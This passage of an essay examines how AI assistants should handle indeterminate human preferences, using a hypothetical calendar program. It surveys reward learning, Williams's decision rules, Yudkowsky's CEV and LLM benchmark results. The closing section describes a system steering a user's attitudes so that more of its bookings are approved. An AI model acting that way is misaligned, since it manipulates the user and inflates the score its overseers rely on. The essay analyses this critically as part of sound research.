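Her answers look noisiest where the two functions conflict most. In the formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive, the noise from swapping one option for another is proportional to the difference between the resulting changes in the two functions. Moving from the workshop to the gala gains 4 on one function and loses 3 on the other, a difference of 7. Moving from the plain workshop to the one with lunch gains half a point on each, a difference of 0. A reward model would therefore represent her as careless about the choices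 that involve the most conflict, even though she is consistent. Since a confident system has no reason to defer to someone careless, it would stop consulting her about those choices.

If the person can say "I can't rank these" and the system learns a set of utility functions, the original result holds again: no alternative is better than deferring to her, as long as she makes no real mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure of training on forced comparisons is "flawed from the start", which is stronger than what they prove. Their proof shows how forced choices could make a rational person look unreliable, and what a system without uncertainty would then do, but it doesn't establish how many of the comparisons in a real training set are like this.

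The remedy only partly fits Dana's case. It assumes that when neither option is better, the person keeps the status quo and the system can leave things as they are. But Dana's Saturday is empty, so she would lose the workshop place if the system did nothing. A set of utility functions would also represent her as definitely having no ranking of the two options, when it is indeterminate how she ranks them. This is still a smaller error than giving her a single function, because lunch would no longer make the program switch between the gala and the workshop.

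### Evidence that runs out and facts that run out

Researchers in AI safety already know that behaviour may not reveal what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we can't infer preferences from the behaviour of someone who may be irrational, even if we favour simpler explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out that people act against their own preferences.

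Dana chose work on fifteen of twenty weekends. Under the Boltzmann formula, this fits a utility difference of 1.1 in favour of work with a β of 1. It fits a difference of 1.1 in favour of family with a β of −1 equally well, because the two minus signs cancel. On the second reading, Dana usually picks what she likes less. We couldn't tell the two readings apart by observing more of her choices, and the second is hardly more complicated than the first. We reject the second because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want, which is sensible but can't be inferred from her choices.

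This result is about evidence. If a woman definitely prefers work, the perverse reading still fits her choices, but it is false. We could find that out from her feelings, since someone who kept picking what she liked less would presumably often be disappointed. On Schwitzgebel's account, her feelings are also part of what makes it true that she prefers work. In Dana's case, we have already taken her feelings into account, and they don't settle which she prefers.

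The two problems look alike to a designer because in both, the data fit more than one hypothesis. An extra assumption can solve the first problem, but it will also appear to solve the second. If we assume that Dana mostly does what she wants, we conclude that she prefers work. If we assume that she mostly means what she says, we conclude that she prefers family. A designer who treats every ambiguity as missing evidence can always remove it by adding an assumption, and will have no sign that the assumption supplied the answer.

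### Systems that never find a choice hard

Wang argues that the difficulty comes from what it means to optimise. Wang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and the two aren't equal. People can often recognise such choices, but Wang thinks current AI agents can't, and calls this the Identification Problem.

An agent with several objectives usually handles them in one of two ways. It can weight each objective and add up the results, which ranks every pair of options and so rules out hard choices. Or it can list the Pareto optimal options, meaning those for which no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The gala and the workshop would both be on that list, but being on it doesn't show that a choice is hard. The list can also include options that are equally good, or that nobody finds hard to compare. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust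 and having a piece of cake are both on it, because the cake does better on one objective.

Wang also describes a study of how to distribute donated livers. Giving sicker patients access to livers from further away reduces regional inequality, but it adds transport time and risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, identified those that were worse than another in every respect, and left the hard choice among the rest to policymakers. But once policymakers have chosen a policy, it ranks patients by a single number, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, so it never flags any individual case as hard.

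Wang expects three kinds of trouble from this.

- Blockage: experts might agree that no exact weighting of fairness against efficiency is the correct one, but an agent that needs exact weights can't follow them in this.
- Untrustworthiness: Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. We would be wary of someone who found that choice easy, and Wang thinks we may be wary of AI agents for the same reason.
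- Unreliability: someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while thinking it over. The booking looks the same in all three cases, so an agent that learns from bookings can't tell what she values.

Unreliability is the most serious of these problems for Dana's program. The argument from trust is weaker, because we have long let ordinary software make choices for us without expecting it to find them hard. Wang accepts this but replies that AI agents have more general tasks and less supervision than ordinary software.

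As a possible solution, Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. The agent acts if all the models rank the same option highest, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. The two utility functions from the earlier example would make a small ensemble. Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive. Someone would also have to decide which weights belong in the ensemble, just as supervaluationists have to decide which precisifications are admissible.

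Even an agent that could identify hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. People can deliberate until they form a preference, but an agent could do this only by changing its own objectives, and it isn't obvious that we should let it. This limit seems to matter little for a calendar program, since Dana should be the one to form any new preference about her Saturdays.

### Language models that fill in the blanks

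Wang doubts that large language models make choices at all, because they predict what a decision-maker would say and have no stake in the outcome. But whether or not it makes choices, a language model with access to Dana's calendar could book the wrong event. She needs to know whether it would detect that her preferences don't determine which event to book.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. In one task, the model saw someone's ranking of 50 items and had to say which of two bundles that person preferred. Sometimes the ranking is enough to determine the answer. For example, she would prefer her first and fourth choices to her second and fifth, because she ranks the first above the second and the fourth above the fifth. But the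 ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer her first and tenth choices to her second and third.

When the ranking settled the question, the models answered correctly 85 to 100% of the time. When it didn't, they said in only 0 to 20% of their answers that they couldn't decide. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held only that item and the other held about 20. A closer look at these answers showed that the models stated this rule as an assumption at most 17% of the time and applied it silently 70 to 100% of the time. Letting them write code didn't help, because they wrote the same assumption into the code.

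Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer can help, but it can also make a model worse at questions that do have an answer. In another task, the models saw a list of statements that one item was preferred to another, and had to work out whether a chain of these statements connected two given items. Without the extra option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised that there was no chain. With it, the model was nearly always right about those pairs, but its score on pairs that did have a chain fell from 100% to 33%. It had become more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both once it had the option, so the trade-off is avoidable.

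In these tasks, the imagined person might well have preferred one bundle, but the prompt didn't say which. So Hosseini and colleagues haven't shown how models deal with someone who has no definite preference. But a model that silently fills in an unstated preference seems unlikely to notice when a person has no definite one, which is harder to spot. Hosseini and colleagues also mention research on moral decisions in which models failed to reproduce the indecision people express about hard choices, which is closer to Dana's case. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

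### The theories of vagueness behind the methods

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) connects debates about AI safety and fairness to the theories of vagueness that different groups seem to rely on.

| Theory | What it says about values, in their account | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Any two values have a ranking, even if nobody knows it yet | Researchers who want systems to learn a reward function from people |
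| Semantic indeterminacy | The relations between values are fuzzy | Engineers and technology enthusiasts who see an opportunity for new systems |
| Value pluralism | Values are incomparable, and no final scheme can order them | Critical theorists who ask whom a formal definition of fairness leaves out |
| Intuitive comparability | People can compare very different values without a common scale | Dobbe and colleagues themselves, following Chang |

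The first row describes reward models and assistance games well. They treat Dana's ranking as something exact that we haven't discovered.

The second row is less convincing. Its main evidence is a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, who wondered whether a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. Someone who hopes to find such a law expects a hidden fact and is therefore closer to an epistemicist. Dobbe and colleagues also worry that the position in this row lets engineers neglect some people's values arbitrarily. But even if values are indeterminate, many ways of weighing them would still be inadmissible, just as some cutoffs for "tall" are.

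Dobbe and colleagues' main example is a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. The ACLU reported false matches, 40% of them people of colour, and concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low for so sensitive a task. Dobbe and colleagues think that more testing can't settle what "safe" should mean here. They want the people affected to be able to object while developers design, train and deploy such a system, and developers to be willing not to build it. This is a sensible way to deal with a disagreement between groups. It offers less to Dana, because the conflict is within one person, who would argue for one priority but act on another.

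### When a definite model does no harm

An engineer could fairly reply that every model leaves something out. A flat map is false but good enough for a walk across town. Similarly, a utility function might be false of Dana and still lead to good weekends for her.

For many of Dana's choices, the model does no harm, because every reasonable description of her leads to the same booking. Both of our functions rank the gala above the webinar, for example, so any weighted average of them does too. A designer can check for this by giving more weight to what Dana says, then more to what she does, and seeing whether the booking changes.

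The model is also fairly safe when people are happy to trade one thing for another at a definite rate. Dana may readily say that a flight one hour shorter is worth an extra £40. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks and to settings like this one, where people are willing to put their values on a common scale.

In other cases, a quick answer matters more than a faithful one. Wang points out that a self-driving car would be pointless and dangerous if it handed every hard choice back to the driver. And if both options are acceptable and the choice is made only once, a made-up ranking is no worse than tossing a coin.

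Repetition changes this. Suppose that Dana can go to either a gala or a workshop with lunch on fifty Saturdays in a row. If she chose for herself each time, she would go to about 25 galas. A program that maximises the rewards we calculated earlier would never send her to one. We couldn't say that the program got any particular Saturday wrong, but the year as a whole would be very different from the one she would have chosen.

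The harm also grows as the program searches more widely. If it compares thousands of possible weekends, the model probably overrates the one with the highest score, which might be a workshop with every small extra a client can think of.

Finally, a made-up ranking can have effects beyond the decision it was made for. Another program might read "prefers work" in Dana's profile and use it to plan her holidays. Dana might also read it and come to agree with it, since people sometimes defend and even adopt answers they never gave.

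## How can a system act well when there is no fact about what someone wants?

A program can often act well even if there is no fact about which of two things someone values more. Dana's program, for example, can choose the gala over the optional webinar, because the gala ranks higher on every precisification. It needs a special rule only when different precisifications lead to different bookings, as they do with the gala and the workshop.

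### When every precisification leads to the same act

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models recognise the easy case, where the missing information wouldn't change the best choice. In one example, a group is choosing an apartment and the model has no information on how two of the apartments compare. If the same apartment is best either way, the model doesn't need to ask.

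Let Γ(*p*) be the set of acceptable actions under a complete set of preferences *p*, where *p* can be any such set consistent with the information the model has. If some action belongs to every Γ(*p*), the model should take it. If every Γ(*p*) contains an action but they have none in common, the model should ask about the missing preference. If every Γ(*p*) is empty, for example because no apartment fits the budget, learning more about preferences won't help, and the model should suggest the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

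The test had 4,320 prompts about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people with each other. The prompts came in pairs. Both prompts in a pair had the same kind of gap or constraint, but it ruled out acting in only one of them, so a model that never chose to act could get at most one prompt in each pair right. Exact solvers computed the correct responses, so the scores didn't depend on another language model's judgement.

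OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time, and was right about both prompts in 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on prompts where it could already have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors on such prompts. The older models that Hosseini and colleagues tested had the opposite fault of silently filling in missing preferences. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues included asking among the responses their models could choose.

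Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from about 86% to 91% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, and to 94% when the prompt also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Dana's program could likewise write down the best booking on each precisification and act if the same booking is best on all of them.

But in this test, someone could supply every missing preference, and there was no category for a question without an answer. If no booking is acceptable under every way of making Dana's values precise, the rule requires the program to ask her, and her reply may create a preference instead of reporting one.

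### Seven rules for one Saturday

Suppose the program has three options. It can keep Saturday free for Dana's family (F), give it to the workshop (W), or hold a provisional place at the workshop (H) and let Dana decide on Saturday morning. The drawback of holding a place is that neither her daughter nor the client can count on her. The table gives invented values for each option on three precisifications, named after the earlier weightings.

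| Option | Talk-heavy | Even | Life-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: keep the day free | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| W: give it to work | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| H: hold a provisional place | 8 | 6 | 8 |

No option is best on all three, so the program needs some other way to choose.

| Rule | Choice | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Best on every precisification | None | Only a list of precisifications |
| Best on at least one | F or W | Only a list of precisifications |
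| Best on the most precisifications | F or W (two each, counting the tie) | We can count or weigh precisifications |
| Highest average | H (7.33, against 7 and 7) | Weights, and a common scale for all three columns |
| Best worst case | H (6, against 4 and 4) | A common scale, and that the least favourable column matters most |
| Smallest maximum regret | H (2, against 6 and 6) | A common scale for what Dana loses by not getting the best option |
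| Worth at least 6 on every precisification | H | A common scale, and a level that is good enough |

The last four rules all choose H, but they rely on comparing numbers in different columns. Within one column, the numbers show how much better one option is than another, but nothing about Dana determines how a point in the talk-heavy column compares with a point in the life-heavy one. If we double the talk-heavy numbers, F has the highest average (10.33, against 10 for H) and W has the best worst case (7, against 6 for H). If we multiply them by four, F has the smallest maximum regret.

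A natural remedy is to rescale every column so that its worst option scores 4 and its best scores 10. H then drops to 4 on the even weighting, and F and W tie for the highest average at 8. The rule "best on at least one" gives the same answer on any of these scales.

The average also depends on how we weight the precisifications. With the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that we used for degrees of truth, F averages 7.9, H averages 7.4 and W averages 6.1.

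More fundamentally, averaging treats indeterminacy as if it were uncertainty. Suppose the program has 300 users, each column is correct for 100 of them, and it can't tell which users are which. If it holds a provisional place for everyone, they get 2,200 points in total, compared with 2,100 from either of the other options, which is a good reason to choose H. But if no column is correct for Dana, the program can't appeal to a group of people like her for whom the average works out.

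Averaging also makes the program overvalue asking, as an assistance game does. If it could learn which column was correct, it would get 10, 7 or 10, an average of 9. It would therefore give up as much as 1.67 points to ask, even though the question has no answer.

Someone who believes in degrees of truth can defend a kind of averaging without appealing to uncertainty. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines a bower bird that values only blue objects. If two new objects are each blue to degree 0.6, together they could add 1.2 to the value of its collection, even though the bird has no uncertainty about their colour. Similarly, a free Saturday might satisfy Dana's values to some intermediate degree. This answers the objection about uncertainty, but the weights and the common scale still need a justification.

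### What to do when it is indeterminate what one ought to do

Williams is mainly interested in moral choices. Suppose you remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so it is indeterminate whether you promised to vote for her. You now think Fred has much better policies. If you have to keep your promises, it is indeterminate how you ought to vote.

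One approach treats indeterminacy about whether you made a promise as ordinary uncertainty and weighs the chance that you did. That seems strange if you already know nothing could settle the question, because you can't sensibly look for evidence or hope for a particular answer. This approach also can't explain why a hard choice can stay hard when one option gets slightly better. If the two options were merely tied in expected value, the improvement would break the tie.

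Another approach gives up the idea that every statement is simply true or false. Suppose "you ought to vote for Mary" is neither, and you may do anything unless it is true that you mustn't. This rule fails in another of Williams's examples. You have promised the bower bird something blue, and you can bring it either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon, but the rule also allows the fork. If truth comes in degrees, you can instead choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree, which is the spoon. On Dana's Saturday, with equal weights, this becomes the rule "best on the most precisifications", which excludes H.

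The remaining approach lets you do anything that isn't determinately wrong, but you then have to make up your mind and treat your words to Mary as a promise, or as not a promise, from that point on. This also allows you to bring the fork, but Williams says a conscientious person would bring the spoon, because it is the only reliable way to keep the promise. Williams leaves open which approach is right, but has worked out this one in the most detail.

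### Choosing capriciously and sticking to the choice

Williams (2014) returns to the cabinet in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. It is indeterminate whether Alpha, who enters the cabinet, is Omega, who comes out. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment that would make Omega rich, but Alpha would have to give up a last party before he goes in. Investing is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't. Refusing is worth 10 if he is Omega and −90 if he isn't.

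If Alpha had an even chance of surviving, he should invest, because investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing an expected value of −40. But his survival is indeterminate, and Williams doubts that he should average the outcomes this way. Alpha would be treating Omega as a stranger if he refused no matter how much Omega would get, and as himself if he invested no matter how little Omega would get. Investing only above a certain payout makes sense if survival comes in degrees or is unknown, but Williams sets both ideas aside. That leaves the possibility that exact copies of Alpha, facing the same offer, would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse.

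Williams describes this pattern with two rules. The first, Caprice, lets an agent choose any option that is best on at least one precisification. A person could follow Caprice and still refuse every time, so Williams adds Randomize, which sets the chance of choosing an option equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best. If we split the tie evenly, F and W would each have a 50% chance on Dana's Saturday, and H would have none.

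Choosing afresh each time can do definite harm. Suppose the program accepts the workshop on Wednesday, and on Thursday the client lets it cancel for a fee that lowers the outcome's value to Dana by one point on every precisification. A free Saturday minus the fee is worth 9, 6 and 3. On the talk-heavy weighting that is better than keeping the workshop, so Caprice allows the program to cancel. But keeping Saturday free from the start would have been worth 10, 7 and 4, so Dana ends up worse off on every precisification, although each step was the best one on some precisification. If the program chose at even odds each time, this would happen in a quarter of such cases.

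Williams's remedy is to record which precisifications remain. When the program accepts the workshop, it rules out the talk-heavy weighting, because accepting wasn't the best option on that weighting. On both remaining weightings, keeping the workshop is worth more than cancelling it (7 against 6, and 10 against 3), so the program can no longer cancel.

It isn't obvious how long a choice should bind. In *Indeterminate Oughts* Williams describes an open-ended resolution, which for Dana would mean that one workshop commits her to work on every similar Saturday. The cancellation case doesn't show that she needs to make that commitment. Consider two separate Saturdays on which the client won't hold a provisional place, and leave out the even weighting, on which F and W tie. Two free days are worth 20 on the talk-heavy weighting and 8 on the life-heavy one, while two working days are worth 8 and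 20. One of each is worth 14 on both weightings, which isn't best on either, so Williams's rule forbids it when we apply the rule to the whole sequence.

But neither two free days nor two working days is better than one of each on both precisifications. A narrower rule would forbid a sequence only if another available sequence is better on every precisification. It would still stop the program from accepting the workshop and then paying to cancel, but it would let Dana alternate. This rule suits her better, since she has divided her time between family and work for ten years without obviously making a mistake.

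### Compromise and delay

H fails Williams's test because it isn't best on any precisification. The same test applies when the stakes are high. In Williams's example, a patient is borderline between life and death, and a doctor can give an expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If the doctor simply didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on some precisifications and no treatment is best on the others. Under the theory, the doctor therefore may not give the cheap treatment and must choose arbitrarily between the expensive one and none.

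Whether a compromise fails depends on which precisifications we count. Suppose we added an equal mixture of the talk-heavy and life-heavy columns. H would be worth 8 on that mixture and the other options would each be worth 7, so the program could choose H. Isaac Levi, whose theory of imprecise belief Williams adapts, allows such mixtures. Williams thinks it would be ad hoc to insist on them when the uncertainty comes from indeterminacy.

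That is reasonable for the question of whether Alpha is Omega, since there is no precisification on which he is half Omega. It is less convincing for Dana. If family could count for anything between 30% and 70% of what she values, an even split is already one of the precisifications, and a compromise will often be best on it. H fails only because we gave it a low value on the even weighting. If Dana minded the uncertainty less than we assumed, H could be worth 8 on that weighting too, and Williams's rule would allow it.

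The philosopher Adam Elga asked Williams what Alpha should do if the broker offers to pay him a bonus, worth one point, to decide five minutes later. Alpha obviously ought to wait. But suppose he expects to choose at random after waiting. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 he would get by investing now. If he isn't Omega, waiting is worth −94, which is worse than refusing now. So Caprice seems to forbid waiting.

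Williams considers several replies. In the boldest, Alpha assumes that he will act rationally later. If he is Omega, he will invest, so waiting is worth 101. If he isn't, he will refuse, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is then best on both precisifications. This reply requires Alpha to really change his mind when he chooses, so that by investing he comes to believe that he is Omega. Williams also offers a less demanding reply, in which Alpha judges each step by whether it belongs to a good overall plan.

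On either reply, the program should let the client hold Dana's place if he would do so at no cost. H is a harder case because it leaves her 2 points worse off on each of the outer weightings.

### A bonus on an unknown option

Williams's theory also has to deal with cases where someone doesn't know which option she is choosing and one choice comes with a small bonus. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of the next two Saturdays has the gala and which has the workshop. The program can reserve only one Saturday for Dana to go out. On the second Saturday she would get a free lunch at either event, worth half a point on every precisification.

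Reserving the first Saturday gives her an even chance of F or W, with an expected value of 7 on all three precisifications. Reserving the second has an expected value of 7.5 on all three, so Williams's rule requires the program to reserve it. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) defends the same conclusion about such cases. Until you know which outcome each option will give you, the bonus is the only thing that distinguishes them, so you have a reason to choose the option with the bonus and no reason to choose the other.

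Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield disagree in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2014). They point out that you may already know what you would think once you learned the date of the gala. If it is on the first Saturday, that day is worth 10, 7 and 4 on the three precisifications, and the second Saturday is worth 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5, so neither is better on every precisification. The same is true if the gala is on the second Saturday. Since you would be free to choose the first Saturday whichever way the coin landed, they think you are free to choose it now.

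For a single choice, it is hard to say who is right. A program that makes many such choices has a stronger reason to take the bonus. Over a hundred choices, it would send Dana to about fifty galas and fifty workshops either way, but taking the bonus would also get her a hundred free lunches, which is better on every precisification. The client can't use this policy to get all her Saturdays, as he could with the reward model, because the lunch comes with a day and not with the workshop.

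### Choosing for someone else

At least on the boldest version of the theory, Alpha makes up his mind by choosing, and that is why his choice binds him. Dana's program can't make up her mind by choosing for her. If it books the workshop on Wednesday, she may be just as divided on Saturday morning, and the booking gives her no reason to think that work matters more. The program still has to avoid pointless cancellation fees, but it can do that by keeping track of its commitments.

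The theory also has an odd consequence for delegation. Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to flip a coin. If Alpha flips a coin, with the same small payment as before, his expected values are again 56 and −94. This time he has no later decision to make rationally, so flipping is best on neither precisification and the theory forbids it. He may choose capriciously between investing and refusing, but he may not use a coin flip to settle it, even though the odds are the same. In Williams's account, one way to settle it by coin flip is to have a friend carry out whichever option comes up. A program that books at random is much like that friend, so even if Dana may choose capriciously herself, it doesn't follow that she may delegate the choice to such a program.

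Williams defends arbitrary choices by arguing that no neutral person could criticise them. Anyone who called the workshop the wrong booking would be taking a side on a question with no settled answer. This is a good reply to complaints about what the program booked, but not to complaints about how it chose. Dana could fairly object if the program always favoured paying clients or ignored a definite promise to her daughter.

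She could also object that it took an unnecessary risk. In a footnote to the 2014 paper, Williams suggests that an option can be permissible but reckless, and that choosing the option with the best worst case may be how to avoid recklessness. We usually expect people to be more careful with our affairs than we are. That gives the program a reason to choose H, if we can justify comparing the columns. A rough comparison may be enough. If Dana would be badly hurt on one precisification and only slightly inconvenienced on the others, we can see which risk to avoid without exact numbers.

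Caprice is easier to defend when the person has asked someone else to choose and little depends on the result. Dana told the program to resolve clashes by itself, which seems to cover an arbitrary choice between two good Saturdays but clearly doesn't cover an arbitrary decision to accept a job in another city.

The choice would also have to actually be random. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested nearly always applied the same unstated rule when a ranking left the answer open, so a language model told to "just pick one" might well pick the same kind of event every week. A random number generator would prevent that, and the program could tell Dana it had used one.

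### Acting on each disposition separately

All of these rules start by representing Dana as columns of numbers. Schwitzgebel advises describing a person's dispositions when neither "yes" nor "no" is right, which suggests another approach. The program could leave open what she values overall and use whichever dispositions matter for the task. For example, if it has to estimate how much of a report she will finish by Monday, it should base the estimate on how she usually spends her weekends.

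Looking at the dispositions separately can also reveal new options. Perhaps Dana's arguments defend only being there when her daughter races, and the part of the workshop that excites her is presenting her own project. If the race is at ten and the presentation is at three, she could do both and miss only the parts that matter less to her. The program would have had no reason to look for this option if it had recorded only "prefers work" or "prefers family". The new option might be best on every precisification, in which case the program wouldn't need a rule for hard cases.

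A program might also try to copy the overall pattern of Dana's life. She chose work on fifteen of twenty weekends last year, so it could give three quarters of her Saturdays to work. This amounts to adopting the life-heavy weighting, which is not neutral, because it follows what she does and ignores what she says.

Sometimes the race and the presentation are at the same time. The program can then use a description of Dana's dispositions to work out how she is likely to feel about each booking, but it still has to choose which one to make.

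### Holding back

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a way to give a very powerful AI system its goals. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act on that instead of on what they want now. The proposal is about humanity as a whole, but two of its terms apply just as well to one person.

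Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where the system can't predict a single answer. There might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, because the outcome depends on something random, on facts the system lacks, or on a calculation too long to finish. He uses "muddle" for self-contradiction. For example, you might want a banana if you didn't get one, but not if you did. In Yudkowsky's proposal, both are reasons for the system to do less. The more narrowly it would steer people's future, the more clearly their extrapolated wishes should agree on the direction.

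LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. It also lists, as one of the proposal's main problems, that human values may not converge. One person's values might not converge either. Dana might settle on family if she thought about her priorities for a month at home, but on work if she did so at the office. The program would have to decide which conclusion counts as what she would want on reflection.

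Spread also covers cases other than indeterminacy. If Dana's answer depends on a fact that the program could look up, the program should do so. If her answer would depend only on where she was sitting when she thought about it, more research won't help, and Yudkowsky would advise the program to hold back. Her case also counts as muddle if she would spend the gala thinking about the client and the workshop thinking about her daughter.

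Holding back also favours one side. If the program does nothing, Dana loses the workshop place, which is the same result as choosing F and the worst option on the life-heavy weighting. If the client had written "I'll put Dana down unless I hear from you", doing nothing would have the same result as choosing W. How Dana spends her Saturday would then depend on the client's wording, though nobody asked him to decide that. In Williams's terms, someone in the program's position is "forced to be nonneutral by circumstance".

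Yudkowsky's proposal has a partial answer. A system that could reshape the whole world has a strong reason to do little when people's wishes are unclear, because its mistakes might be enormous and permanent. Doing little isn't neutral, but it leaves what happens to many people's decisions, which they can go on correcting. A calendar program has a much weaker reason to hold back, because it affects one Saturday whether it acts or not.

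Dana's program should therefore wait when waiting leaves both options available and does little harm. If waiting would take one of them away, doing nothing is just another option, and the program should judge it by the same rule as the rest.

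## Should a system refuse to make an indeterminate attitude definite?

Dana's program can book the gala or the workshop without settling whether she values family or work more. But it could also settle this, by accident or on purpose. We can call it sharpening when a system makes an indeterminate attitude definite. Dana's program could do this in four ways.

- It could sharpen its record, by writing "family first" in her profile.
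- It could sharpen its act, by booking the gala as if she definitely preferred it.
- It could sharpen her attitude as a side effect. It asks which event she prefers, she says "the gala", and a month later she cares more about galas because she said so.
- It could sharpen her attitude on purpose, by picking photographs, reminders and arguments that lead her to put family first.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the program could book the gala without changing the profile, or change Dana's mind without storing anything. So a good reason to refuse one may not be a reason to refuse another. The program can't really refuse to sharpen acts, since something will happen on Saturday whatever it does. The remaining questions are what it may write down about Dana and how it may change her.

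### Keeping a divided record

If it is indeterminate whether Dana values family or work more, "family first" isn't a true description of her. It would be more accurate to record her dispositions, as Schwitzgebel advises.

Software can store something like an indeterminate attitude. *NRR-Phi* (2026), a technical paper on keeping ambiguity in a system's memory, gives the example of someone who says "I love them, but being with them hurts". Its method stores the two halves as separate entries, gives each a weight of 0.96 and marks them as conflicting. A chatbot could then acknowledge both feelings, instead of treating one as the real one or listing pros and cons. That this would help anyone is still a hypothesis.

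Dana's entries would need a slightly different format, because most of the conflict isn't in what she says. They would have to record when she favours each side, since two entries of equal weight would otherwise look like two definite preferences or a tie.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes assistants that record a user's values in a form she can inspect and contest. If she mentions "healthy living", the assistant would find out which parts of health she cares about, perhaps enjoying exercise more than getting good test results. This protects her against mistakes in the record, but it also makes it easier to turn an indeterminate attitude into a definite one. A user who had never considered enjoyment and test results separately has to do so to answer. Even an accurate record could influence her when she reads it.

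Accuracy is a good reason to refuse to make a definite record, since a more accurate one takes little effort. But aiming for accuracy doesn't protect Dana, because if the program wrote "family first" and then persuaded her to put family first, the record would become accurate.

### Whose decision it is

Another argument for refusal is that people have to settle for themselves what they value. Richard Moran, who writes on self-knowledge, distinguishes not knowing what one feels from not knowing what to feel. Dana might learn what she feels from evidence about herself, but if she doesn't know what to feel, she has to make up her mind, and evidence can't replace that decision.

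McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, describes Moran's thought experiment about someone with complete and perfectly reliable knowledge of her own mind. She could still be a spectator, with no more say over her thoughts than a telepath reading them. A perfect profile could leave Dana in that position. She would learn from it how she spends her weekends, but she would still have to decide what to do about it.

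In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran considers his critics' question of what is supposed to be wrong with being a spectator of oneself. A spectator's knowledge could help Dana, since a count of her working weekends might shock her into changing them. It would be an evasion only if she treated the count as settling her own question for her.

McGeer, who has developed related ideas with Philip Pettit, thinks we have "maker's knowledge" of our attitudes. When someone asks what we think, we consider what we ought to think and then commit ourselves to living accordingly. Other people rely on this commitment and hold us to it. If our conduct doesn't match, we can change it, retract what we said, apologise or explain.

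On this view, "family comes first" is partly a commitment, and a program that overrules it because of last year's calendar treats Dana as something to predict. But the view also lets other people hold her to her word. Her husband could fairly say, "You told me family came first, and this is the sixth Saturday." He would be asking her to live up to her statement or withdraw it, and the choice would still be hers. A program could send the same reminder, though she probably wouldn't owe it the explanation she owes him.

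Getting help with a decision doesn't necessarily make it less one's own. *therapeutic self knowledge* (2015), a blog post on Moran's account, describes a depressed patient who discovers with her therapist's help that she believes she is worthless. On reflection, she decides that this belief is false and that she is basically all right. The post treats this as a possible turning point because she commits to a new view of herself, but it raises doubts about whether rational deliberation matters as much as Moran thinks. If those doubts are right, Dana might also make up her mind by spending a few weekends differently and finding that she is glad she did.

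Chang gives commitment an even larger role. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that the reasons we already have can run out, so that learning more won't tell us what to do. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) points out that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or to scuba dive. Facts about their psychology don't seem to explain this fully, so Chang proposes that we can make something a reason by an act of will.

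Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, develops this idea for romantic love. When you make a promise, you gain a reason to keep it under a general rule that people have a reason to do what they promised. According to Chang, a commitment to a partner itself creates the special reasons of the relationship, without relying on such a rule. If Chang is right, Dana's program couldn't supply the missing reason by gathering more data, and it couldn't make the commitment for her.

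Many people will find it strange that willing something could create a reason for it. They could say instead that a commitment changes only Dana's plans and desires. The argument for refusal still holds, because those plans and desires ought to be hers.

This argument is strongest against a system that deliberately makes Dana's attitude more definite when she hasn't asked it to. It is weaker when the change is a side effect, since any conversation about her priorities might have that effect, and nobody thinks her friends should avoid the subject. It has little force against making a single booking, because she has delegated that decision and can stay as divided as she was.

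### Clearer preferences and better scores

A system that shapes people's attitudes can also make itself look successful. Suppose the designers judge Dana's program by how many of fifty bookings she approves. While she is divided, she approves half of them, which gives the program a score of 25. Now suppose it spends the first ten weeks steering her towards work, and after that she approves 90% of its bookings. Its score rises to

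10 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.9 = 41.

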